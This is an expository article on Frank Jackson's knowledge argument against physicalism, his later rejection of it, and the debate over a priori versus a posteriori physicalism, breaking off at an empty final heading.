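# Frank Jackson's rejection of his own knowledge argument, and the debate over whether he was right

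## What did the knowledge argument say, and what does it assume?

The knowledge argument is an argument against physicalism, the view that the world, minds included, is wholly physical. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson set out its best-known version in a 1982 article and defended it in another in 1986. His argument concerns an imaginary scientist named Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. It seems that she learns something when she finally sees one. If she does, there is more to know than the physical facts. Jackson changed his mind in the late 1990s and has since rejected the argument and defended physicalism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. Other philosophers still defend the argument, and those who reject it often disagree about where it goes wrong.

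### Physicalism and qualia

A physicalist can accept that there are pains, hopes and courts of law, but holds that the physical facts settle all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) explains this with a comparison from the philosopher David Lewis. A picture made of dots on a grid may be symmetrical or cluttered, but there is nothing to its symmetry beyond the pattern of the dots, and no two pictures could differ in symmetry without differing in a dot somewhere. For a physicalist, the world's physical features are like the dots and its mental features are like the symmetry, so no possible world could match ours in every physical respect but differ in what anyone feels.

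Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, did not strictly define "physical". He used it for the kind of information that physics, chemistry and biology provide, together with whatever comes along with it, including the functional role of a brain state (its typical causes and effects). Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, added that physicalism is the bold thesis that the world is entirely physical, whereas nearly everyone could agree that it is largely physical. He concluded that if physicalism is true, anyone who knows everything physical knows everything, and the whole argument depends on this claim. If someone could know everything physical without knowing everything, our world would differ from a world in which complete physical knowledge is complete knowledge. Since the two worlds are physically the same, the difference would have to be non-physical, and physicalism would be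 false of our world.

The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like to have it, such as what it is like to see red. Qualia are the properties of experiences that make up this character. Jackson, who called himself a "qualia freak", gave as examples the hurtfulness of pains, the itchiness of itches and the experience of tasting a lemon. In his 1982 article "Epiphenomenal Qualia", he held that qualia are non-physical and that they have no effects on the physical world. The second claim is called epiphenomenalism.

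Jackson knew of quicker arguments against physicalism. One is that no physical description captures the smell of a rose, so physicalism is false. He thought this a perfectly good argument, but useless against anybody who does not already find the premise obvious. He had a similar complaint about arguments from the possibility of creatures physically just like us but without any consciousness, since some people sincerely deny that such creatures are possible. He wanted an argument with premises "obvious to all, or at least to as many as possible", and tried to provide one using two stories.

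### Fred and Mary

The less famous story is about Fred, who has better colour vision than anyone on record. He sorts a batch of ripe tomatoes into two groups by colour, and if someone shuffles them while he is blindfolded, he can later sort them into the same two groups. He says he sees two colours where the rest of us see one, and that they look as different to him as yellow and blue. Physiologists find that his visual system separates two bands of wavelengths within the red part of the spectrum. Jackson argued that they could learn everything about Fred's eyes, brain and behaviour and still not know what the extra colour is like. If surgeons later transplanted Fred's optical system into someone else, people would say that we would at last know what Fred had been trying to tell us. That would mean we had not known everything about Fred before, even though we had all the physical information.

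Jackson uses Mary to make the same point with ordinary people and familiar colours. She is a brilliant scientist, specialising in the neurophysiology of vision, who has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television monitor. She acquires all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky and use words like "red" and "blue". She knows which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how this leads through the nervous system to someone's saying that the sky is blue. Jackson saw no difficulty in her learning all this without colour. Otherwise, he remarked, the Open University, which taught by television, would have had to broadcast in colour.

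Then Mary leaves the room, or someone gives her a colour television. Jackson thought it "just obvious" that she will learn something about the world and about our visual experience of it, so her earlier knowledge must have been incomplete. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that some information is not physical and that physicalism is false.

Jackson put the argument into numbered form in 1986, in reply to the philosopher Paul Churchland. In slightly different words it runs:

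1. While she is in the room, Mary knows every physical truth about other people.
2. While she is in the room, there is some truth about other people that she does not know, because she learns it when she leaves.
3. Therefore, some truths about other people are not physical truths.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Jackson called the premises highly plausible but did not claim to have proved them. He thought high plausibility was about as much as one could expect in this area of philosophy.

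### Three claims in one intuition

Both stories rest on the conviction that no amount of physical knowledge is enough by itself for knowing what an experience is like. Daniel Stoljar and Yujin Nagasawa, who edited a collection of essays on Mary, named this the knowledge intuition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into three claims about Mary. The first is that she knows everything physical before she leaves. The second is that she learns something when she leaves. The third is that if both of those are true, she could not have deduced what she learns from what she already knew.

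The premise that Mary knows everything physical assumes that every physical fact can be learned from lectures and diagrams. She doesn't need to know all of physics. As Byrne (2006) observes in *There's Something About Mary*, it is enough if she knows the comparatively small body of physical facts that determines the facts about colours and colour experiences. Stoljar raises a more serious doubt, suggesting that physical theory describes only what things are disposed to do. If physical things also have an inner nature that the theory omits, then Mary's lessons omitted something physical.

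Most readers immediately accept that Mary learns something. Jackson pointed out that she will not greet her first tomato with "ho, hum". People outside philosophy seem to agree. In a survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, 82 per cent of respondents answered that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. This is good evidence that the premise is widely shared, which is what Jackson wanted in 1982, but much weaker evidence that it is true, because none of the respondents knows what it would be to have complete physical knowledge.

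Jackson admitted that Mary's ignorance would not threaten physicalism if she had merely failed to think hard enough. A person can know the axioms of geometry and miss a theorem, and nobody concludes that the theorem concerns some further realm. But he found it very hard to believe that Mary's case is like this. However good she is at logic, she will not say on leaving the room that she could have worked it all out before. Howell (2015) notes that deducibility in this debate depends on whether the right connections exist between the truths, regardless of whether any actual person could trace them.

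Philosophers had appealed to the knowledge intuition long before 1982. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), C. D. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who perceives the structure of atoms and can work out everything about ammonia except how it smells. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Nagel argued that facts about a bat's experience of its sonar are accessible only from the bat's point of view, though he thought it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism is false. Mary's case is harder for physicalists to answer than either of these. A physicalist can reply that the archangel would know the smell, but anyone who holds that Mary already knows what red is like has to explain why she appears to find out when she leaves the room.

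### What exactly did Mary not know?

When Mary sees a tomato, she has a new kind of experience. Jackson accepted that this alone is no problem for physicalism, though he thought the story showed more than this. While Mary was in her room, she had never experienced red, so there were no facts about her own experience of red for her to be ignorant of. Once she is out, there are such facts, but a physicalist can accept them, since her brain has changed too.

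Jackson argued that the trouble for physicalism is what Mary learns about other people. While she did her research, other people were looking at tomatoes and having experiences with a feature that was conspicuous to them and hidden from her. She already had complete physical knowledge of those people, so he concluded that what she did not know about them was not a physical fact.

Martine Nida-Rümelin devised a variant, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that separates the new experience from the new knowledge. Marianna, like Mary, begins in a black-and-white setting. She then moves to a place with red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but no bananas and no view of the sky. She looks at four slides, one red, one blue, one green and one yellow, and wonders which has the colour that the sky has for normal people. She has now experienced blue, but she still does not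 know that the sky gives other people that kind of experience. She may even guess that it looks to them as the red slide looks to her. She finds out only when she sees the sky. Mary gains the experience and the knowledge at the same moment, so her story makes them easy to confuse.

Gertler (2005) argues in *The Knowledge Argument* that the argument would still work if Mary took a hallucinogen in her room and accidentally experienced red, so long as she could not tell whether it was the experience people have of tomatoes or the one they have of grass. For the same reason, it does not matter whether she can imagine red. Jackson claimed that she would not know what seeing red is like, and if physicalism were true, she would know this without having to imagine it.

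Churchland objected that the argument proves too much. If a dualist, someone who believes in non-physical properties or substances, lectured Mary about them on her black-and-white television, she would still learn something on leaving the room, so the argument would also refute dualism. Jackson replied that black-and-white lectures can plausibly convey everything in physics and neuroscience, but dualists don't have to say that they convey everything about qualia. The reply is fair, but it shows that the argument depends heavily on the assumption that whatever is physical can be taught in a lecture. A physicalist who gives up that assumption can avoid Jackson's conclusion in the same way.

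### From a gap in knowledge to a gap in the world

Moving from what Mary cannot work out to a conclusion about what the world contains requires a further premise, which takes some terminology to state. A truth is a priori if reasoning alone can justify it, and a posteriori if justifying it requires observation. "Socrates is mortal" is an a posteriori truth. But given that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, one can conclude by reasoning alone that Socrates is mortal, so those two truths together a priori entail the third.

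Let P be the complete physical truth about the world and Q the complete truth about minds. Stoljar and Nagasawa call the statement "if P then Q" the psychophysical conditional. Physicalists generally agree that it is necessary, meaning that there is no possible world where P is true and Q is false. Whether it is also a priori, or knowable by reasoning alone, is a separate question. In Lewis's picture the corresponding statement is both, because someone with a list of all the dots could work out that the picture is symmetrical without looking at it. Other statements seem to be necessary but not a priori. If a bottle contains CH3CH2OH, it must contain alcohol, because that compound is what alcohol is, but a person could understand the formula perfectly well and still be unable to tell by reasoning that it is the formula of alcohol.

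Jackson's argument needs the psychophysical conditional to be like the case of the dots. Byrne brings this out in a longer version, which he takes to be how Jackson and most other writers now understand the argument. In outline:

1. In her room, Mary knows all the physical facts about colour experience.
2. If physicalism is true, these a priori entail all the other facts about colour experience.
3. So if physicalism is true, Mary can get to know all of those facts without leaving the room.
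4. When she leaves, she learns something that she could not have got to know inside.
5. What she learns is a fact.
6. Therefore physicalism is false.

Byrne believes that even this version has a fundamental flaw, because Mary cannot deduce a conclusion unless she is able to think it. He imagines a monkey who is a superb logician and knows that there are seventeen peanuts on the floor. It is a theorem that there are exactly seventeen plane symmetry groups, the basic kinds of repeating wallpaper pattern. So it follows a priori that there are as many peanuts as plane symmetry groups, but the monkey will never reach this conclusion, because he has no concept of a symmetry group. Perhaps Mary in her room is in the same position, and cannot even wonder whether tomatoes look *this* way to people. Physicalism does not guarantee that she can. Marianna's case makes it less clear that Byrne is right,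 since when she looks at her slides, she can already ask the question about the sky but still does not know the answer.

### Where a physicalist can resist

A physicalist can deny that Mary learns anything. Daniel Dennett takes this view. He thinks we fail to imagine knowing every physical fact, and instead picture someone who merely knows a great deal.

Other physicalists accept that Mary gains something but deny that she learns a fact. Lewis and Laurence Nemirow hold that she gains abilities, such as the ability to recognise and imagine experiences of red. Earl Conee holds that she becomes acquainted with a quality, much as someone gets to know a city by going there.

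A physicalist can also grant that Mary gains factual knowledge but say that she already knew the same fact in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who is in Amsterdam but believes that he is in Venice. If he has forgotten that he is John, he may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he comes to think "I am in Amsterdam", he knows something in a new way, though many philosophers would say that he has learned no new fact about where anyone is. On this view, when Mary sees colour she comes to know in a new way a fact she already knew, and physical facts can necessitate the facts about experience without entailing them a priori. Most physicalists who have answered the argument say something of this kind, but Gertler reports that Jackson continued to oppose it after he became a physicalist, and came to hold that what it is like to see red can in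 principle be deduced from the physical facts, even if we may be unable to carry out the deduction.

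## Why did Jackson stop believing that the argument is sound?

Jackson gave up the knowledge argument because keeping it required him to hold that qualia are non-physical and have no physical effects, and he could no longer believe this. He eventually decided that if qualia were like that, nobody would have a good reason to believe in them. He concluded that the argument must contain a mistake, though he could not yet say where it was.

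### How the change came about

Jackson wrote that the argument fails, and gave his reason, in *Postscript on Qualia* (1998), a four-page note in a volume of his essays. Nagasawa, in *The Knowledge Argument Against Dualism*, dates the announcement to that year, after Jackson had defended the argument for sixteen years. Jackson explained more fully where it fails in *Mind and Illusion* (2003) and returned to the subject in papers of 2007 and 2019. Some philosophers instead cite his 1995 postscript to "What Mary Didn't Know" as the place where he changed his mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued there that if physicalism is true, a rich enough account of the physical world would allow someone to deduce the facts about minds. Jackson held that view before and after he changed sides, so the postscript is not a retraction.

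Jackson described his change of mind in *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* (Garvey 2011), an interview for The Philosophers' Magazine. He had been a dualist for years, and his teacher Michael Bradley had some good arguments for the view. The 1982 article began as a lunchtime talk to psychologists at Monash University, who understood that he was one of the few dualists left and wanted to know why. He always thought that dualists should be open about the drawback of their position, which he took to be epiphenomenalism. We know enough about the world, he said, to know that the extra properties he believed in were not guiding his pen as he wrote about them. But he came to see his defence of this position as "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense".

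For a while after that, he thought the argument had to be wrong but did not know why. He did not accept that the mistake was obvious, because the clever people who rejected the argument gave quite different accounts of it. Jackson described the same state of mind in 2003, writing that he had for some time been confident that the arguments against physicalism go wrong somewhere, "but where is somewhere?" Most of this period probably fell before 1998, since one paragraph of that year's postscript already outlines his later answer, which relies on the idea that experiences represent how things are.

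It can be reasonable to reject an argument without knowing which step is wrong. Someone who sees a proof that 1 equals 2 can be sure that it contains a mistake before finding the division by zero, because they have reasons independent of the proof for thinking that 1 is not 2. Jackson needed a similarly independent reason to doubt that Mary learns a non-physical truth, and he found one by asking what causes our beliefs about qualia.

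### Qualia without physical effects

Thomas Huxley, who defended epiphenomenalism in the nineteenth century, compared the mind to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the work of the engine without influencing it. Jackson argued only that one can hold a narrower view, on which mental states may have effects but certain of their properties, the qualia, make no difference to anything physical. A pain may make someone pull a hand away, but on this view its hurtfulness plays no part. Jackson left open whether qualia affect other mental states. He thought they might have to if people are to be aware of having them, a concession that matters for some of the later objections.

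In 1982 Jackson answered three standard objections. One was that it seems obvious that people avoid pain partly because it hurts. Jackson replied that two things can look like cause and effect when something else causes both. In a western, the image of Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen, and then the image of John Wayne's head moves in the same direction. The first image does not move the second, because the projector and the film produce both. Something in the brain might likewise cause both the hurtfulness of a pain and the attempt to avoid it.

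Another objection is that qualia presumably evolved, so we should expect them to help animals survive, which they could hardly do without physical effects. Jackson answered that some traits evolve as by-products of useful ones. A polar bear's heavy coat slows it down, but a warm coat has to be heavy, and the warmth helps the bear more than the weight harms it. He suggested that qualia are by-products of brain processes that are useful for survival.

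The remaining objection is that we judge that other people have experiences partly from their behaviour, and it is unclear how behaviour could be evidence of qualia that never cause it. A footprint, for example, is evidence of a foot because feet make footprints. Jackson replied that if he reads in The Times that Spurs won, he has excellent evidence that The Telegraph has reported the same result, although neither paper gets its results from the other. The match caused both reports, so he can reason back from one report to the match and then forward to the other report. In the same way, an epiphenomenalist can reason from someone's behaviour back to the brain events that caused it, and then forward to the qualia that those events also cause.

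Even someone who accepts these replies may complain that qualia explain nothing and that we cannot understand how they fit into nature. Jackson agreed, but did not count this against qualia. He argued that we evolved to understand what we needed to survive, and understanding epiphenomenal qualia would never have helped. He imagined intelligent sea slugs at the bottom of the ocean whose science works well in their own surroundings. Some of their philosophers wrongly conclude that it can describe everything, and Jackson thought physicalists might be making the same mistake.

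These replies show at most that epiphenomenalism could be true, which is all Jackson claimed for them. They do little to explain how people come to know about their own qualia, and this question led him to change his mind.

### The argument from causes

Jackson began the 1998 postscript with a comparison to motion. Suppose someone tells you where an object is at every moment. On one theory, motion is just being at different places at different times, and if that is correct, you could deduce everything about the object's motion. But if objects had a further property that explained why they are at different places at different times, and that did everything else we associate with motion, then that property would be motion, and a list of positions would leave it out. Whether the deduction is possible therefore depends on what our world is like. Jackson came to think that the same is true of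 experience. He now held that in our world one could, in principle, deduce what experiences are like from the physical facts, although in some possible worlds nobody could.

His evidence for this comes from how we acquire and keep our knowledge of experience. Seeing red leaves a memory trace, which sustains our knowledge of what seeing red is like when we are not seeing it. He added that a false memory trace would be enough, so it had always been a mistake to say that someone must have seen red to know what seeing it is like. If a surgeon gave Mary the trace that other people get from looking at tomatoes, she would know what seeing red is like.

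Jackson then proposed, as a rough maxim, that we should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causal origins requires. Suppose a woman hears a thud downstairs and believes there is a burglar. If she discovers that the cat knocked over a vase, and that this fully explains the noise, she no longer has a reason to believe in the burglar. There might still be one, but the cat explains why she came to believe it.

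Applied to Mary, the argument runs as follows:

1. Mary's change from not knowing what it is like to see red to knowing it has a purely physical causal explanation.
2. We should not hold opinions that outrun what the best theory of their causes requires.
3. If the causes of an opinion are purely physical, the best theory of them does not require anything non-physical.
4. Therefore, what Mary learns does not outrun how things are physically.

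Jackson did not state the third step separately, but his argument needs it, along with some account of how a rule about what we may believe can support a conclusion about what Mary learns. The maxim cannot show that there are no non-physical qualia, just as the discovery about the cat cannot show that there is no burglar. But Mary learns something only if she comes to know it, and it is natural to say that she does not know something she has no good reason to believe. So if the maxim is right, she cannot learn about non-physical qualia even if they exist. That would undermine the knowledge argument, which depends on her learning a truth of that kind.

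### Why he withdrew the newspaper defence

The newspaper story shows that we can know about something without its causing our belief. A man who has read only The Times has good reason to believe that The Telegraph's report exists, even though that report need not have had any effect on him. Jackson still accepted this in 1998, but he now denied that it helps the epiphenomenalist.

The reader of The Times can infer what is in The Telegraph only because he knows that football matches generally cause reports in both papers. He knows this because newspaper reports have affected him and other people. Someone who had never encountered any trace of a second newspaper would have no grounds for inferring that it had reported the match. In Jackson's view, the reader's right to his belief still depends on causal effects of the right kind, even though this particular Telegraph report did not produce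 them.

On the epiphenomenalist's view, qualia have never had a physical effect on anyone. To infer qualia from brain events, we would first have to know that brain events of that sort cause qualia. We could learn this from our own case only if we already knew about our own qualia, and how we know about them was the problem in 1998. The newspaper defence assumes this knowledge and shows how to extend it to other people, so it cannot explain how we got it.

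Jackson still took seriously the possibility that science reveals how things are related and what they cause but not their intrinsic nature, although he hoped and believed that this was wrong. But he no longer thought that this possibility could support the knowledge argument. If neither we nor Mary can ever know the intrinsic nature of things, it can't be what she learns when she sees a tomato. He told Garvey that pains would hurt just as much in a world that was physically just like ours but had a different fundamental nature.

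### Does the argument beg the question?

William Robinson, who has himself defended epiphenomenalism, replied in *Jackson's apostasy* (2002) that the causal argument is "subtly question-begging" and that Jackson's attempt to explain away the intuition about Mary is inadequate.

The premise most open to this charge is that Mary's new knowledge has purely physical causes. An epiphenomenalist can agree that light from the tomato affects her eyes, that this changes her brain, and that the change makes her say she never knew red looked like that. A physiologist could in principle trace the whole sequence without finding a gap. But a dualist need not accept the further claim that knowing what red is like consists entirely in such physical changes. If Mary's knowledge partly consists in having the quale, or if the quale helps to cause the knowledge, then the physiologist has not fully explained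 what she knows.

Jackson said that the maxim is of little use when the question of which causal theory is best is too close to the question under discussion. He thought that sensory states were not such a case, because we know that our knowledge of them has purely physical causes. A dualist can reasonably reply that they are exactly such a case. The evidence that physical causes are sufficient concerns physical events, such as what Mary says and what happens in her brain. It supports Jackson's premise only if her coming to know what red is like is also a physical event.

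Robinson concluded that false memory traces do not materially affect the force of the knowledge argument, and this seems right. The argument requires only that Mary cannot find out what seeing red is like by reasoning from her lectures. A surgeon who implanted a memory trace would produce the same change in her that seeing a tomato would, rather than give her a better lecture.

### Can an epiphenomenalist say that Mary learns anything?

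Other philosophers had already seen a conflict between Jackson's two views. Watkins (1989), in *The knowledge argument against the knowledge argument*, raised an objection that several others later made independently. Mary supposedly gains knowledge because she has experiences with new qualia. If qualia have no effects, they cannot increase her knowledge, so Jackson cannot hold both that she learns about them and that they are epiphenomenal. Stjernberg (1996), in *Not so epiphenomenal qualia*, based a version of this objection on a causal theory of knowledge, on which we can know about something only if it is suitably connected with the causes of our belief. He concluded that we have no knowledge of epiphenomenal qualia, though he acknowledged that the argument had problems.

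In *An Inconsistency in the Knowledge Argument* (2003), Campbell argued that Jackson could not coherently combine his case against physicalism with his case for epiphenomenalism, so Jackson could establish at most that qualia are non-physical. If Campbell is right, this does little to help physicalists, because someone who finds the story of Mary convincing can keep its conclusion and give up the claim that qualia have no effects.

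Nagasawa (2009), in *The Knowledge Argument and Epiphenomenalism*, named this the inconsistency objection. He noted that Jackson had called it the most powerful reply to the knowledge argument he knew of, yet nobody had discussed it critically. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to answer it. The first uses Jackson's concession that qualia may affect other mental states. If Mary's new knowledge is non-physical, her qualia can cause it without affecting anything physical. The second, which the encyclopedia credits to Nagasawa, is that a causal theory of knowledge is wrong for knowledge of what experiences are like.

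The second answer has some appeal. We know that there is no largest prime number, although numbers do not cause anything, so not all knowledge requires causal contact. Perhaps people know what their experiences are like through direct acquaintance with them, rather than through the experiences' effects. Gertler (2019), in *Acquaintance, parsimony, and epiphenomenalism*, argues that if Mary's new knowledge requires such acquaintance, this casts doubt on claims that physicalists often make about mental causation and the simplicity of their view. If acquaintance can justify a belief without causing it, Jackson's maxim looks too strict.

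These answers may remove the contradiction, but they have a very odd consequence. When Mary remarks on how red looks, her remark is a physical event, so an epiphenomenalist has to explain it without mentioning her qualia. If her knowledge of her qualia is also non-physical, it can't be part of the explanation either, and she would have made the same remark without it.

David Chalmers, who rejects physicalism, calls the general problem the paradox of phenomenal judgment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we should expect to be able to explain people's judgments about qualia in physical or functional terms. But if the knowledge argument is sound, qualia seem to have no part in the explanation, even for the judgment that qualia cannot be explained physically. For example, on the view Jackson held when he wrote his 1982 article, a man physically just like him but without qualia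 would have written exactly the same article, and would have been wrong. This does not prove that Jackson was wrong too, and Chalmers still accepts the knowledge argument, but it is difficult to keep trusting an argument after realising that one would have written it whether or not it was true.

### Does it refute the knowledge argument or only epiphenomenalism?

The causal argument is much stronger against epiphenomenalism than against dualism in general. An interactionist dualist holds that non-physical mental states and the body affect each other. On this view, the quale of Mary's first experience of red helps to cause her new belief and what she says about it. Jackson's maxim would then support her belief that there are non-physical qualia, since the best theory of how she came to hold it would have to mention them.

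Jackson dismissed this possibility in one bracketed sentence, "Dualist interactionism is false", and gave no argument for it. Those who agree with him usually appeal to causal closure, the principle that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. If the movements of Mary's mouth have sufficient physical causes, there seems to be nothing left for a quale to cause. Epiphenomenalists accept closure too, so assuming it isn't the same as assuming physicalism. But closure is a substantial claim about how the brain works, and an interactionist will ask for evidence of it.

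In Jackson's original story, Mary can explain what people say about colours without mentioning anything non-physical. He chose epiphenomenalism because he already believed that qualia do not influence what people say and do. His 1998 argument therefore has considerable force against the position he had defended. Anyone who accepts both closure and the claim that Mary discovers something non-physical has to say that what she discovers makes no difference to anything she says about it. Jackson found this too hard to believe, so he denied that she discovers anything non-physical, whereas an interactionist would reject closure. Russellian monists try to keep both claims by locating consciousness in the inner nature of the physical causes.

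The causal argument is incomplete even for someone who accepts closure. Byrne observes that it "leaves the mistake in the knowledge argument undiagnosed". Jackson concluded that what Mary learns does not go beyond the physical facts. Physicalists can accept this conclusion whether they think that she comes to know an old physical fact in a new way or that she gains only an ability. But Jackson now also believed that she could in principle have deduced what she learns while still in her room, and nothing about the causes of her knowledge shows this.

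## Why does Jackson think a physicalist must say Mary could work it out?

Both before and after he changed his mind, Jackson believed that if physicalism is true, someone who knew every physical fact could in principle deduce what it is like to see red. A physicalist who accepts this is an a priori physicalist. An a posteriori physicalist agrees that the physical facts necessitate the facts about experience, but denies that anyone could work out the facts about experience from the physical facts by reasoning alone. Howell notes that a physicalist has to choose between these views.

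Jackson first heard about physicalism in the 1960s from J. J. C. Smart and David Armstrong, two of its best-known defenders in Australia. Jackson (2019), in *Physicalism and the A Priori*, recalls that they analysed our words for mental states to show how a person's mental life could in principle be deduced from enough information about the brain. They persuaded him that a physicalist more or less has to be an a priori physicalist. Many physicalists now disagree, and they answer the knowledge argument in a way he has always rejected.

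### The popular reply

The answer comes from the work of the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued that water is necessarily H2O, although chemists had to discover this. There could have been a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different molecular structure, and in Kripke's view it would not have been water.

It took experiments to find out what water is, but nobody concludes from this that water is non-physical. An a posteriori physicalist thinks that experience is related to the brain in the same way. On this view, the physical facts necessitate what seeing red is like, even though Mary cannot deduce it from them, perhaps because she lacks concepts that people get only by having the experience. The knowledge intuition is then correct, but it is compatible with physicalism.

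This position is attractive because it lets a physicalist agree with almost everything Jackson said about Mary in 1982. Jackson objects that the example of water does not support it.

### Water and H2O

Jackson discussed the example in his 1995 postscript to "What Mary Didn't Know". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the inference he considered:

1. H2O covers most of the planet.
2. Therefore, water covers most of the planet.

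If the premise is true, the conclusion has to be true as well. But a person could understand both sentences, accept the first and still wonder about the second. Jackson explained this by saying that the premise gives only part of the physical story. It locates the H2O without describing how H2O behaves. H2O also fills the lakes and oceans, looks clear, has little or no taste and is the stuff that English speakers call "water". In short, it plays the water role. With this information added, the inference becomes:

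1. H2O covers most of the planet.
2. H2O plays the water role.
3. Therefore, water covers most of the planet.

Anyone who understands the word "water" can now reach the conclusion by reasoning alone. They couldn't do so before Jackson supplied the missing physical information. Mary already has all the physical information. If physicalism is true, she needs no further information, so she should be able to work out the facts about experience in the same way.

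The argument works only if we can know a priori that water is whatever plays the water role. Jackson defended this in 2019 by pointing out that people knew there was water in their glasses long before they knew any chemistry. They knew that the glasses contained the kind of stuff that people drink, that falls from the sky and that fills the oceans, which he calls "the watery stuff". They can't have known that the glasses contained H2O. The chemists who discovered the composition of water around 1800 relied on the same knowledge when they chose what to experiment on, and nobody thinks they needed another experiment to check that the watery stuff was water.

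But part of the water role is looking clear and having little taste, and these are facts about how people experience water. The deduction therefore works from physical information alone only if the physical facts settle how things look and taste, which is the point in dispute. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, accept that most truths about water follow from the physical truths only if the truths about appearances do. So the example supports, at most, the conditional claim that Mary could deduce what red is like if physicalism were true.

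### Two ways to ask what water is

Jackson had a more general argument for this conditional claim, based on the two-dimensional account of necessity. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the oceans contain a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical make-up, called XYZ. We can ask two questions about such a liquid.

The two dimensions are two ways of assessing the sentence "Water is H2O." The first is to ask what we should say if our own oceans turned out to contain XYZ instead of H2O, and always had. We should then say that water is XYZ. The second is to ask what we should say about a merely possible planet with XYZ in its oceans, given that ours contain H2O. Kripke's answer is that the planet has no water. "Water is H2O" is necessary because, once we hold fixed what water actually is, the sentence is true of every possible world. Chemists still had to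 investigate, because they did not know whether their own world had H2O or XYZ in its oceans.

On this account, when a necessary truth has to be discovered, what people lack beforehand is some ordinary information about which of several possible worlds is theirs. Now suppose that physicalism is true and that Mary knows the complete physical truth. She already knows which world is hers, so there is no further information of this kind for experience to give her. If she still can't deduce what seeing red is like, her ignorance must differ from that of the early chemists. (This assumes that her physical terms conceal nothing about the physical world, which a Russellian monist would dispute.)

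An a posteriori physicalist can reply that the link between brain states and experiences is a special kind of necessity. On this view, no possible world has the same physical facts without the experiences, but reasoning cannot rule such a world out. Chalmers calls this a strong necessity. Chalmers and Jackson note that some a posteriori physicalists, including Brian Loar and Katalin Balog, accept that the link may be unique in this way. Their position is consistent, but they can no longer defend it by saying that experience is just like water.

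### Temperature

Jackson did not repeat the two-dimensional argument in "Mind and Illusion". He gave a different one there, based on the discovery that the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, which depends on how fast they are moving. The reasoning behind this identification runs as follows:

1. Temperature in gases is whatever does such and such, for example whatever makes a gas feel hot and press on the walls of its container.
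2. Mean molecular kinetic energy does these things.
3. Therefore, temperature in gases is mean molecular kinetic energy.

The second premise is a scientific discovery. Jackson argued that the first must be a priori and must come from our concept of temperature.

Suppose that it is not. Scientists know that molecular motion explains everything they wanted temperature to explain. They could conclude that temperature in gases is mean molecular kinetic energy, or that gases have no temperature, only moving molecules. Scientists have sometimes drawn conclusions like the second. When chemists learned to explain burning in terms of oxygen, they decided that phlogiston, the substance that burning things had supposedly released, did not exist.

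More research would not help scientists choose, because it would only produce more facts about molecules. "What relevant information are we waiting on?" Jackson asked. He thought the concept of temperature settles the choice. Anything that does what temperature does is temperature, so there is no further question about whether gases are really hot.

Some philosophers reply that an identity needs no explanation, since nothing explains why a thing is itself. Jackson doubted this but thought it irrelevant. Even if nothing explains why temperature is molecular energy, we still need a reason to believe that it is, and in particular to prefer this view to the view that there is no temperature. Simplicity is not enough of a reason, because a theory with molecular energy and no temperature is just as simple.

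Ned Block, a philosopher who has argued with Jackson about these questions for decades, thinks the two-step procedure leaves something out. In *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, he describes it as first defining a property by what it does and then finding the physical property that does it. He objects that when two mental states feel alike, a physicalist should be able to name a physical similarity that makes them feel alike. Phenobarbital and diazepam both put people to sleep, but they are different chemicals, and saying that each has some property that causes sleep does not identify a physical property they share. Similarly, an octopus and a human might each have a state that plays the role of pain. Even if Mary could deduce this, Block would still want to know what physical property makes the two states feel the same, if they do.

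### Bare physicalism

Jackson then extended the argument beyond temperature to everything we believe about the world. He started with Bertrand Russell's suggestion that the world might have come into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils, history books and apparent memories. No observation could refute this, but we reject it because it is contrived and nobody has a good reason to accept it.

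Jackson compared it with what he called the bare physicalism hypothesis. On this hypothesis, the complete physical account of the world is true, and so is whatever follows from it a priori, but nothing else is true. If the facts about colour experience do not follow a priori from the physical facts, then on this hypothesis there are no such facts. Jackson argued that an a posteriori physicalist has no good reason to reject it:

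1. If physicalism is true, the physical nature of the world completely determines all our evidence.
2. The bare physicalism hypothesis fits this evidence. Unlike Russell's hypothesis it is not contrived, and it is as simple and explains as much as we could reasonably ask.
3. So a physicalist can have no reason to believe in facts that do not follow a priori from the physical facts.

An a posteriori physicalist will say that the hypothesis describes something impossible, because the physical facts necessitate further facts about experience. Jackson answered that this would not help, since we could never know it. Some theists believe that God exists necessarily, although no one can prove it by reasoning alone. They still have to give the rest of us a reason to believe in God, and they cannot do this by saying that a world without God is impossible. Jackson thought that an a posteriori physicalist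 must likewise give us a reason to believe in experiences.

This argument is convincing about things we believe in because they explain our evidence, such as the age of the Earth, but less convincing about experience. My belief that I am in pain does not seem to depend on pain being the best explanation of something else I have observed. An a posteriori physicalist can say that we know about our experiences by having them, and that we therefore know that bare physicalism is false if it leaves them out. Jackson could answer that, for a physicalist, knowing about a pain is itself a physical matter, so it cannot provide evidence beyond the physical facts. But his opponents agree that this knowledge is a physical matter, and deny only that someone who knew all the physical facts could deduce that it is knowledge of pain.

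A dualist can use the same point against all physicalists. If we are more certain that we have experiences than that physicalism is true, and Jackson is right that a physicalist has no reason to believe in anything Mary could not deduce, then anyone convinced that she could not deduce what red is like should give up physicalism. Jackson's argument makes a posteriori physicalism look hard to maintain, but it doesn't show whether an a posteriori physicalist should accept that Mary could deduce what red is like or give up physicalism.

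### Block and Stalnaker's objections

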